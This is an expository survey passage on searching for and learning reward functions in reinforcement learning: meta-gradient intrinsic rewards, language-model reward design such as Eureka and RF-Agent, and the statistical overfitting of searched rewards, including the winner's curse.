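In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), only the reward function passed from one lifetime to the next. Each lifetime lasted many episodes and began with a random policy and a newly drawn task. The agent learned only from this reward function. The outer loop trained the reward function to maximize the lifetime return, which is the total extrinsic reward over all the episodes, with later reward counting for less.

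The reward function was a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier inputs. It received the agent's full history of states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings, so it could reward the first visit to a place but not the tenth.

Calculating the full meta-gradient would mean tracing the effect of each reward through every later update, and a lifetime can contain thousands. Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five. To account for what happened afterwards, they trained a second network, the lifetime value function V, to estimate the extrinsic return still to come from the history so far. The outer loop then used

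G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

where r₁ to rₙ are the extrinsic rewards in the next n steps. Suppose agents that find a hidden goal early usually do well for the rest of their lives. V then rises as soon as an agent finds the goal, and the outer loop can credit the rewards that led it there without following the rest of its life.

The researchers trained a separate reward network for each of four small worlds:

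| World | Task | Episodes per lifetime | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal that stays in one place for the whole lifetime | 200 | Visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then going back to it |
| Random ABC | Go to one of three objects whose values last for the lifetime | 50 | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one, and always avoiding B |
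| Key-Box | Fetch a key, then open one of three boxes | 5,000 | Fetching the key first, then finding the best box |
| Non-stationary ABC | Go to one of three objects, two of which swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Going to the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the lifetime return matters. At the start of each lifetime, the value of A is drawn at random between −1 and 1, that of B between −0.5 and 0, and that of C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while one that knows the values of A and C and picks the better earns about 0.40. Trying A once earns 0.25 less on average than going to C, but knowing its value adds about 0.15 to each later episode. An outer loop that scored each episode separately would count a bad result from A purely as a loss.

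The learned reward led agents to a nearly optimal strategy in this world. In one example, where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. The reward network could carry results from one episode to the next, which the agent's policy couldn't do.

In Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward found and used the goal more efficiently than agents with the extrinsic reward or with a bonus for rarely visited places. The bonus kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, while the learned reward stopped doing so because no lifetime had contained a second goal. This curiosity depends on there being exactly one goal, so it is much narrower than a general taste for novelty.

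Key-Box had more than 3 billion states because the key, the boxes and the agent were placed at random in every episode. Agents trained with the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. Picking up the key earned no extrinsic reward, but every box in every lifetime required it, and the learned reward made use of this.

In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted sooner when the values changed. The network could learn the timing only because the swaps came at the same points in every agent's lifetime.

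Zheng and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed or changed. The reward did much worse without the lifetime history. Training it to maximize the return of one episode instead of the lifetime return also reduced performance in every world except Empty Rooms.

These reward functions are much more complex than a taste for sweetness. The network stores what the agent has found and computes what it should try next, so a lot of the learning happens in the reward function. The comparisons also gave the learned reward an advantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because the other rewards contained no knowledge from earlier lifetimes.

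### New controls and a new learner

Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML finds a starting policy that adapts quickly to a new task, and RL² trains a recurrent policy to do well over a whole lifetime. RL² did better than the learned reward, which is unsurprising because its agents could already move around the grid. An agent with the learned reward began by moving randomly but eventually performed about as well as RL² and better than MAML.

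The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in Random ABC. Policies from RL² and MAML did badly because they had learned the old controls. New agents learned successfully from the same learned reward, and also did so when the researchers added four diagonal moves. The reward depended on changes in the agent's situation, regardless of which command produced them.

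They then tested the reward with a different learning algorithm. It had been developed with actor-critic agents, which learn by policy gradient with the help of value estimates, but it also helped agents that learned by Q-learning. This is direct evidence that a learned reward can be useful to a learner other than the one it was developed with, at least when both learners are small and solve the same task.

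In the tests that Zheng and colleagues describe as generalisation to changed dynamics, only the effects of the agent's commands changed. The 5 × 5 room, the three kinds of object and the ranges of their values stayed the same. The tests don't show how the reward would work in a room with walls, or in a lifetime where B was the best object.

### Short horizons and full memories

A gradient computed through five updates covers only a small part of most lifetimes. In Key-Box, the agent updated its policy every 16 steps and its lifetime could last 500,000 steps, or about 31,000 updates. The lifetime value function extends the horizon beyond those five updates, but it has to learn from earlier lifetimes which histories lead to later success. The discount factor shortens the horizon again. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than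 1%.

A gradient computed through only a few updates can miss most of a reward's long-run effect. Suppose that in the two-action example each update also pulls θ a tenth of the way back towards zero, to keep it from growing without limit. For η close to zero, one update changes θ by 0.25η, five change it by about 1.02η, and a very long series changes it by 2.5η. A gradient through five updates therefore captures 41% of the final effect. It has the right sign in this case, but a gradient through too few updates can have the wrong sign if a reward lowers fitness at first and raises it later, as a reward for childhood play might.

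Evolution has no such limit because it scores the whole lifetime, however the agent learned. In the boxes world, a search could credit a reward for effects 10,000 steps later, but only by simulating every lifetime to the end. A gradient-based outer loop can improve the reward many times during one lifetime.

Computing the gradient through more updates also takes more memory, because the computer has to keep the policy at each update and the experience it learned from. A policy with a million four-byte weights takes up 4 megabytes. Storing a copy for each of five updates takes 20 megabytes, and for 31,000 updates it takes 124 gigabytes, not counting the experience. An evolutionary search needs only the final score, so it can discard these records.

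Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, avoid tracing a gradient through the agent's updates. Their outer loop changes the reward so that the policy gradient under it points in the same direction as the policy gradient under the extrinsic reward. This gives nearly the same result as looking one small update ahead, and in the two-action example it gives exactly 0.0625. They apply the method to weights on listed events, as in Capture the Flag, where they consider evolution too computationally demanding. The method works best when the extrinsic reward already points the agent the right way, and it has no direction to match if the agent has never earned any extrinsic reward.

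### Correcting a designer's faulty hints

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, found another way around the memory problem. If the agent keeps learning until its policy stops changing, its learning gradient is zero. After a small change in the reward, the policy must move to a point where the gradient is zero again. An equation for that condition gives the size and direction of the move without any record of the path. In the two-action example with the pull towards zero, the policy settles when

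ησ′(θ) − 0.1θ = 0

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Near η = 0, this gives θ = 2.5η, the full effect of the long series of updates.

Their method, BARFI, uses this calculation to correct a designer's hints. The designer writes a primary reward, which is correct but often sparse, and adds a hint, such as a bonus for heading towards the goal. BARFI learns a weight for each, which can vary with the agent's situation, and also learns a third reward term. The outer loop scores the resulting policy by the primary reward alone. It also favours a low discount factor, so that the combined reward indicates good actions immediately.

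In one grid, an agent received 100 for reaching a goal in the corner and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square. Agents could earn more by going round and round the centre. BARFI learned to penalise the centre, which cancelled the bait. Gupta and colleagues also tested good and bad hints on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and MountainCar, in which it drives an underpowered car out of a valley:

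| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint simply added | Shaping formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, bonus for copying a good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bonus for copying a bad policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, bonus for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, bonus for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Simply adding the hint works if the hint is good, but on CartPole a bad hint ruined the agent's performance. BARFI did well in all four cases, though it wasn't always the best.

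The last column is a poor test of potential-based shaping because the hints depended on the agent's actions, while the guarantee behind shaping requires potentials that depend only on states. If an agent always takes the recommended action and has a discount factor of 0.99, a hint of 1 becomes 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 at each step, so the formula turns good advice into a small penalty. It can also turn bad advice into a useful reward, which may be how the formula reached 500 with the bad hint. Gupta and colleagues have a stronger argument against proper shaping. They prove that, for policy-gradient agents, it leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

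On HalfCheetah, the designer added a penalty for effort. All the methods learned with the usual penalty, but when it was four times as large, only BARFI and a version of it that records the whole path made progress.

BARFI can learn to ignore a bad hint because it evaluates the results against the primary reward, but it cannot detect a mistake in the primary reward itself. Its gradient also assumes that learning has settled. An animal that dies young, or lives in a forest that keeps changing, may never reach that point, so how good a reward is for it depends in large part on how well it does while it is still learning.

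### Small informed steps and large blind ones

The two-action example also shows that a meta-gradient can need far fewer tests than an evolutionary search. Suppose the search compares η = 0.1 with η = 0. After one update, the agent trained with η = 0.1 is only 0.00625 more likely to pick the first action. Each test of an agent gives a 0 or a 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it takes 25,600 tests of a candidate to bring the standard error down to half that difference. The same tests can each give an estimate of the meta-gradient, which is 0.125 when the agent picks the first action and 0 otherwise. These estimates average 0.0625 with a standard deviation of 0.0625, so four tests bring the standard error down to half the average.

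Evolution can compensate by making bigger changes. Setting η to 10 raises the probability of the first action to 0.92, and about six tests are enough to notice the change. That works well with one parameter, but the reward network in Random ABC had more than 33,000 weights in its memory layer alone, and a large random change to all of them would almost always do harm. A gradient gives a slope for every weight at once. Zheng and colleagues trained that network with 200,000 outer updates, which took roughly 250 million simulated steps. The exhaustive search for box-opening rewards took about 108 billion steps to choose seven numbers, although it simulated every lifetime in full.

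However, a gradient only leads uphill from where the search starts. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, a slightly larger reward for fish might only distract an agent from eating worms, even if it lived long enough to gain more from fishing. The gradient would then lead back to worms, while a large mutation could reach the better reward. Evolution can also search over programs, where a change such as replacing an addition with a multiplication has no gradient.

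Learned networks are also harder to read than a short program such as FAST. To find out what the reward networks encouraged in the small worlds, Zheng and colleagues had to plot the networks' outputs for particular situations and histories. For the Atari games, the 2018 paper could show little more than the average reward for each action and how much it varied. The variation shows that the reward depended on the situation, but not which features of the situation mattered. Readability depends mostly on the encoding, since an evolved network would be just as hard to read, while a short list of weights learned by gradient avoids the problem. But gradients encourage the use of large networks by making them practical.

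### Learning the update rule instead

A reward is only one part of the rule by which an agent learns. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used meta-learning to find the whole update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) took this approach much further. In that system, the outer loop keeps the task's reward fixed and changes how agents learn from it.

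Lehman's (2025) commentary describes Oh and colleagues' system, in which a "meta-network" defines a space of possible learning algorithms. Agents learn to play Atari games with the current algorithm, and the system uses their performance to improve it. Agents using the resulting rule learned to predict some new things. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions identified upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's own choices would be.

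According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first rule, Disco57, averaged 13.86 on the Atari games, higher than earlier rules designed by people. This average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Because the rule was developed on Atari games, its results on other benchmarks are better evidence that it is useful in general. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game that looks nothing like Atari. None of the three was used in its discovery. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered on a more varied set of environments and performed even better.

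These tests are much broader than one in a 5 × 5 room with three objects. They suggest that an outer loop that searches across enough environments can find something that carries over to very different tasks, but they concern update rules, not rewards. An update rule can work in any game because each game supplies its own score, whereas a learned reward has to indicate what is worth doing, which differs between games. However, a designer can give a learned reward to a different kind of learner, as Zheng and colleagues did with Q-learning, whereas replacing the learner would discard an update rule.

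Few researchers have compared outer loops on equal terms, so it is also hard to tell which works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between methods for meta-learning whole algorithms. The reward experiments lack such comparisons too. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned rewards with hand-designed bonuses and transferred policies, but not with rewards that evolution found for the same worlds.

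## Language models as the source of candidate rewards

A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code, can rewrite a whole reward function at once and draw on what people have written about the task. Random mutation ignores the function's purpose, and a gradient can change it only in small steps. If a designer asked for a reward function for the fig-eater, the model's first answer might include a reward for eating, a smaller one for getting closer to a fig and a penalty for falling into the stream, which random programs would contain only by luck.

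A search that starts from sensible candidates can work with hundreds of them, whereas the box-opening experiment tested 54,000 and the curiosity search 26,000. But a language model's candidates also reflect human assumptions. People had apparently not tried the curiosity program FAST because it looked too simple, and a language model that writes what people tend to write might not propose it either.

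### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, took over Singh and colleagues' definition of the problem and had the language model GPT-4 write the candidates as Python code. The search for one task works as follows:

1. Give the language model a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, without any reward code. The environment code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the position of a fingertip.
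2. Ask for 16 reward functions. Each must return its separate terms as well as their total.
3. Train a policy with each one that runs, all in parallel, and score the policies with the task's fitness function.
4. Summarise how training went under the best reward, listing the fitness and the size of every term at several points.
5. Give the language model this summary and the best reward's code, ask for 16 improved versions, and return to step 3.

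Eureka runs five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, so it tries up to 400 reward functions for each task.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward function added a term for correct rotation to a term for the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, but the distance term gave a higher reward when the fingertip was further away. Later versions replaced it with a term that rewarded closeness, made the rotation term stricter and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

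The summary in step 4 helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term to change. For instance, if a penalty stays near zero throughout training, it probably needs a larger weight. When Ma and colleagues left the individual terms out of the summary, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of simulated robot, and 20 of the tasks required a pair of robot hands. They reported in 2023 that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is 83%. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the expert rewards, which favoured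 the experts.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have simply reproduced the experts' rewards. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better. GPT-4's training data also ended in September 2021, about when the benchmarks began to appear. The expert rewards may well be in the training data of later models.

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from an expert's reward. This improved the results on every task they tried, even where the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at recognising which quantities matter but less good at combining them.

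In another test, people replaced the automatic summary with written comments on how a humanoid robot ran. The resulting policy was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the policy from the ordinary search. The fitness function had left out something that people cared about, and an automated search could not have detected the omission.

### Later searches with the same robots

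Eureka's performance relative to experts depends heavily on the language model. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka on seven of the tasks, with a limit of 80 candidates each. On their scale, 0 is the performance of agents trained directly on the fitness function and 1 is the performance of agents trained on the expert's reward. Eureka averaged 0.63 with the small model GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with the larger GPT-4o.

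About half of the second figure comes from one task, opening a cabinet, on which the expert's reward worked badly. Without that task, the average with GPT-4o is about 1.2. On some two-handed tasks, such as stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap, Eureka with the small model achieved less than half the success rate of the experts' rewards, even with 512 candidates.

Gao and colleagues' own method, RF-Agent, averaged 1.70 and 2.68 on the same scale. Eureka builds each round on the single best reward from the round before, so its search can get stuck. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a branching tree and chooses where to continue by favoring branches that have high scores or have been explored little. It then prompts the language model for a particular kind of change, such as adding a term, adjusting weights, borrowing from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree or trying something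 different from the existing rewards.

*MLREF* (2026) describes another search on 17 tasks from the same simulators. For each task, it runs three complete searches, keeps the best reward and trains new agents on it with five fresh random seeds. Eureka and RF-Agent also retrain with fresh seeds, which guards against reporting a reward that won through a lucky run. But the new agents are trained on the same task that the search used to choose the reward.

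A language model can also redesign what the agent observes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search over observations and rewards together, guided only by whether agents succeeded. Agents in grid puzzles mostly needed better observations, while robots often needed better rewards. Searching for either one alone failed badly in at least one type of environment, so when a reward search fails, the cause may be what the agent can observe.

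### A proposer that learns from its results

Eureka gives its language model earlier results as text but never trains it, so each new search starts with the same model. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model that writes the rewards, which they call the proposer. The proposer is a language model with half a billion parameters, and the agents are somewhat larger language models that learn to solve text-based tasks.

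The researchers split the training tasks at random, with 80% for training agents and 20% for validation. At each outer step, the proposer writes eight rewards and one agent trains with each. The agents' success rates on the validation tasks then serve as rewards for the proposer, which compares each score vᵢ with the average v̄ and standard deviation σ of the group:

Aᵢ = (vᵢ − v̄) / σ

The update makes rewards with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For example, if four rewards scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, their A values would be 1.12, 0.87, −0.87 and −1.12. The outer loop needs only these scores, so it doesn't have to compute a gradient through hours of the agent's learning.

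The proposer can't write arbitrary code. It can only combine four building blocks using numbers and arithmetic. For tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent also labels each action, for instance as exploration or planning, and a simple rule scores whether the label fits the action. The other blocks, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are the average scores over the first, middle and last thirds of the attempt. One reward that the proposer wrote was

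g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

A successful attempt with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0, so its reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. In mathematics, the blocks check whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required format, whether the solution has numbered steps and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text.

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions. In one, every agent starts from scratch, and the search produces a single reward. In the other, agents continue from the best agent of the previous round, as in Capture the Flag, and the search produces a sequence of rewards. The researchers then trained new agents with the chosen reward or sequence and tested them on data the search had not used.

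ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text, such as putting a watch in a safe, and ScienceWorld of school science tasks, such as measuring a melting point. These are the success rates in per cent. "New" tasks are of kinds absent from both the search and the agent's training:

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 71.1 | 29.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
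| Average of the four blocks | 85.4 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 |
| Best earlier hand-designed reward | 87.9 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| One searched reward | 89.1 | 65.0 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| Sequence of searched rewards | 88.3 | 76.4 | 95.3 | 31.3 |

On new kinds of ALFWorld task, agents with the single searched reward succeeded more than twice as often as agents with a plain average of the same blocks, and the sequence of rewards did even better. In ScienceWorld, the sequence more than doubled success on familiar tasks but made almost no difference on new ones.

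The gains in mathematics were smaller. The agents trained on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Averaging the blocks raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.6% to 86.5% but lowered it on MATH from 58.8% to 55.8%, presumably because the agents focused too much on formatting. The single searched reward raised both, to 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile by comparing it with other searches given the same budget on GSM8K, using a smaller agent. The trained proposer's reward led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a reward from GPT-4o, which was given earlier scores but not trained on them, and 76.5% for the best random proposal. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. When the researchers reversed the formatting block so that it penalised the right format, the proposer learned to give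 it a negative weight. The full search for a single reward takes 40 to 128 training runs.

### Rising scores and overfitting

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proposer doesn't overfit to the validation tasks, because the average validation and test scores of the agents from each outer step both rose during the search. This is evidence against one kind of overfitting, in which the proposer finds rewards that help only with the particular examples in the validation set, since test scores would then have stalled or fallen while validation scores rose. The evidence is stronger for ALFWorld, where the test tasks were of new kinds, than for mathematics, where the test and validation questions came from the same collections.

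However, both averages can also rise just because the proposer stops writing the worst rewards. A reward that punishes success produces an agent that fails both validation and test tasks, so eliminating such rewards raises both averages.

This accounts for nearly all the progress in the one ALFWorld run for which Cheng and colleagues list individual rewards. The average validation score rose from 0.44 in the first step to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. In the fourth step, the proposer wrote the same reward three times, and it scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893, so the 0.003 difference between the best scores is well within the range of chance. In this run the proposer clearly learned to avoid bad rewards, but there is no sign that it learned to improve on good ones.

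Despite the rising scores, a reward may also suit only one type of learner or environment. The agents behind both curves were the same size, learned with the same algorithm and acted in the same kind of text world. Cheng and colleagues mention searching with a small agent and then training a large one to save computation, but they haven't tried it.

Not every project keeps the test data out of its search. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search through 50 rewards for mathematical reasoning. The search ranked the rewards by their scores on the GSM8K test set and gave those scores to the language model to guide the next round. The best reward's score on that set is therefore partly a result of using the same set to select it.

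### Reward weights for a humanoid robot

A trained proposer doesn't have to be a language model. In *InterReal*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary reinforcement learner in the outer loop to help a humanoid robot pick up or push a box. In the inner loop, the robot learns to reproduce a recorded human movement. The robot's reward has many weighted terms, including ones for matching the joint angles, keeping the box in the right place and avoiding excessive force.

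The outer loop adjusts these weights repeatedly during training. It observes the robot's state and the progress of learning. Its own reward depends on how the errors in the positions of the joints, the other body parts and the box have changed.

In simulation, the robot completed the movement without falling in 96% of tests when picking up a box and 87% when pushing one. The better of two existing methods that the researchers had adapted for this robot achieved 85% and 79%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Liang and colleagues also made the training data more varied by shifting the box in the recorded movements. Better evidence comes from a separate test on picking up a box, in which the robot followed the movement least accurately when the outer loop had no influence on the weights and most accurately when it had a small influence. Liang and colleagues also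 demonstrated both tasks on a real robot.

### Training aids and drives

Most rewards from these newer searches are much narrower than an animal's hunger, which is useful in any forest and for any behaviour that leads to food. Eureka and RF-Agent run a separate search for every task, and a reward for turning a cup with two hands would be useless to a four-legged robot. Liang and colleagues' weights suit one movement at one stage of training. These rewards help an agent learn something that the designer has already specified. Cheng and colleagues' rewards cover several kinds of household task, but each task still needs its own test of success, g₁.

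Ma and colleagues came closer to reusing a reward when they taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first searched for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained an agent with it. The agent then continued training with the same reward, but on a sequence of orientations that made the pen spin, and it learned to complete many spins in a row. A new agent trained on spinning from scratch with the same reward didn't complete a single spin. The reward therefore carried over to a harder task, but the two tasks were closely related and the agent had to learn the easier one first.

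A reward function can cover more tasks if it takes the goal as an input. *GRACE* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote one reward program for many levels of BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions. The program took both the instruction and the state of the world as inputs. However, the search inferred this reward from demonstrations, not from the fitness of agents trained on it.

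When researchers do test on tasks that were absent from the search, they often transfer the trained policy rather than the reward. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a policy trained to open a tap with a robot arm then had to close a drawer or press a button. Cheng and colleagues similarly trained agents on familiar tasks with the searched reward, then tested them on new kinds of task. These tests don't show whether the reward would help an agent learn a new kind of task.

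In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) gave their search no task. One language model takes the population of rewards and the policies trained on them as input and selects a new kind of behaviour to try. A second model writes the reward code. The search keeps a reward if the policy trained on it scores higher on that reward than every other policy in the population and beats random behaviour.

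In one simulation, the search produced a reward that trained a two-legged "cheetah" to gallop backwards. In a card game with no set goal, the search moved from rewards for sorting cards to rewards for patterns involving prime numbers. Once, a policy trained for an arithmetic puzzle scored higher on several other rewards than the policies trained on those rewards. Those rewards died out, and the search later created new ones.

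The researchers then froze 15 of the card-playing policies. On ten card tasks not used in the search, a new agent learned only which frozen policy to use at each point. After 10,000 episodes, it beat agents trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in about 62% of comparisons. Without the model that plans for the whole population, the figure was 53%. These comparisons don't count the computation used to evolve the policies.

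This search produces many goals rather than an aid to reaching one, but it selects them differently from evolution. Hunger persists in a species because it helps animals survive, while a reward in Habitats persists because a policy can master it, whether or not the behaviour is useful for anything else. Bolouri and colleagues reused only the policies on the ten new tasks, so it remains unknown whether any of the evolved rewards would help a new agent learn those tasks.

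## Three ways a searched reward can overfit

A search produces a reward function and a score for it. The score can be misleadingly high for three reasons: the winning function was lucky in the lifetimes used to score it, it suits only the learning algorithm and settings used in the search, or it relies on regularities that hold only in the selection environments. All three are forms of overfitting, which means fitting the cases used to make a choice so closely that the result doesn't carry over to others.

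Researchers can tell how a reward has overfit by changing one part of the set-up at a time. Suppose a search for the fig-eater's reward finds one that scores 0.80, where 1 is the best possible life. If many new agents of the same type average 0.72 in the same forests, luck accounted for the other 0.08. If agents with a different learning algorithm average 0.40, although they do well with other rewards, the reward depends on the learner. If the original type of agent averages 0.20 in a distant forest where other rewards work well, the reward depends on the forests used in the search.

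### The winner's curse

A candidate's score is its true expected fitness plus an error, because the outer loop averages a limited number of lifetimes. For a candidate picked in advance, the error is zero on average. But the winner of a search wins partly because its error was high, so its score tends to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse.

Suppose 100 reward functions are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best-looking one scores about 2.5 standard errors above its true fitness. If the true fitness is 0.50 and the standard error is 0.04, the winner seems to have a fitness of 0.60, although it is no better than the other 99. The overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates:

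| Equally good candidates | Average overrating of the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 54,000 | 4.25 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in decisions such as choosing between investments. Someone who trusts the estimated values and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. In a correction to some of the paper's numbers, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart, since a clearly better option doesn't need luck to win. In many reward searches, the candidates' true values move closer together, which is less favourable. CMA-ES, for example, draws its later candidates from around its earlier winners, so many of them are nearly equal.

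If the candidates really are equal, the overrating misleads the designer but doesn't harm the agents. It does harm them when a worse reward outscores a better one by luck. Suppose a search has found a reward with a true fitness of 0.60 and a score of 0.61. It then tries 50 more candidates, each with a true fitness of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.05. The best of these will score about 0.66 on average, so the search will almost certainly replace the good reward with a worse one. Stopping earlier would have given a better result. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this overtuning and studies it in searches for the settings of learning programs, where researchers have known about it since at least 1997.

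The simplest remedy is to score the finalists again with fresh random seeds, because the errors in the new scores are independent of the errors that helped the finalists win. In the 2026 study by Metoyer, all three finalists from the CMA-ES search scored lower the second time. If the designer then picks the best of three finalists by their new scores, that choice introduces a smaller winner's curse, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's fitness needs another set of seeds. Giving every candidate the same seeds, as Alet and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because a reward can still win by happening to suit those seeds.

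Smith and Winkler also propose correcting the scores with Bayesian statistics, which moves each score towards the average. Suppose the true fitness of candidates averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one candidate scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. Because the standard deviation and the standard error are equal, the best estimate of its fitness is halfway between 0.50 and 0.80, at 0.65. Another candidate that scored 0.75 with a standard error of 0.03, because it was tested over more lifetimes, would only drop to 0.73. The correction can therefore change the winner when a search scores some candidates more thoroughly than others.

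### How many lifetimes are enough?

A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how wrong the scores can be. If fitness always lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of M independent lifetimes misses a candidate's true fitness by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2Mε²)

With |R| candidates, the chance that at least one average misses by that much is at most |R| times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

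ε = √[ (ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / (2M) ]

of the true value. The search for box-opening rewards tested about 54,000 candidates in 200 environments each. With δ = 0.05, and fitness rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε is about 0.19. The winner could therefore be up to 0.38 worse than the best candidate, if its own score was 0.19 too high and the best candidate's was 0.19 too low. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 73,000 lifetimes per candidate, or 3.9 billion in total.

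These figures are cautious because the inequality allows for fitness that jumps between 0 and 1 from one lifetime to the next. Real errors are usually smaller. ε depends much more on the number of lifetimes than on the number of candidates, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. Testing 54,000 rewards instead of one only doubles ε, while halving ε takes four times as many lifetimes.

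The lifetimes have to be drawn independently from the whole range of environments the designer cares about. Running ten thousand seeds in the same two mazes gives a precise score for those mazes, but it still samples only two mazes.

Above all, the bound covers only new lifetimes drawn from the same distribution as those in the search. A million lifetimes in forests where everything sweet is nutritious provide no information about a forest with sweet, poisonous berries. After the search, if one lifetime in five takes place in such a forest, average fitness could be up to 0.2 lower than the search's estimate, however many lifetimes the search used.

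### Rewards that suit one learner

The optimal reward function always depends partly on the learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how strong this dependence can be. They call a reward function overfit to a learner if another reward function does worse with that learner but better across all the learners and settings in which people might use it.

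Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water in different corners. The agent ran for many episodes of 200 steps, and fitness was the total number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Each reward function was a table of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Each number had nine possible values, so there were 6,561 tables. They discarded those that obviously rewarded the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196.

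They trained ten Q-learning agents on each table for 2,000 episodes, then repeated the experiment with other settings. The most extreme reversals occurred when they changed the discount factor. Here are two of them, with fitness averaged over 1,000 further agents in each case:

| Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Fitness at γ = 0.99 | Fitness at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
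| −0.05 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | about 99,100 | about 9,900 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | about 5,200 | about 93,500 |

A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value when the discount factor is 0.99, but only 0.1% when it is 0.5. Agents with such different horizons understandably need different rewards, but the two complete rankings had surprisingly little in common.

Booth and colleagues compared rankings of rewards with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means they agreed on about 53.5% of pairs. It was 0.04 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.11 for two learning rates. Part of this disagreement may be noise, which pulls tau towards zero, since each score was the average of only ten agents.

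The best rewards transferred between discount factors better than the rankings suggest. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward had an average fitness of about 98,100. If the search had used 0.5 instead, its first choice would have reached about 60,100 at 0.99, a loss of 39%, and its second choice would have reached 93,200, a loss of only 5%.

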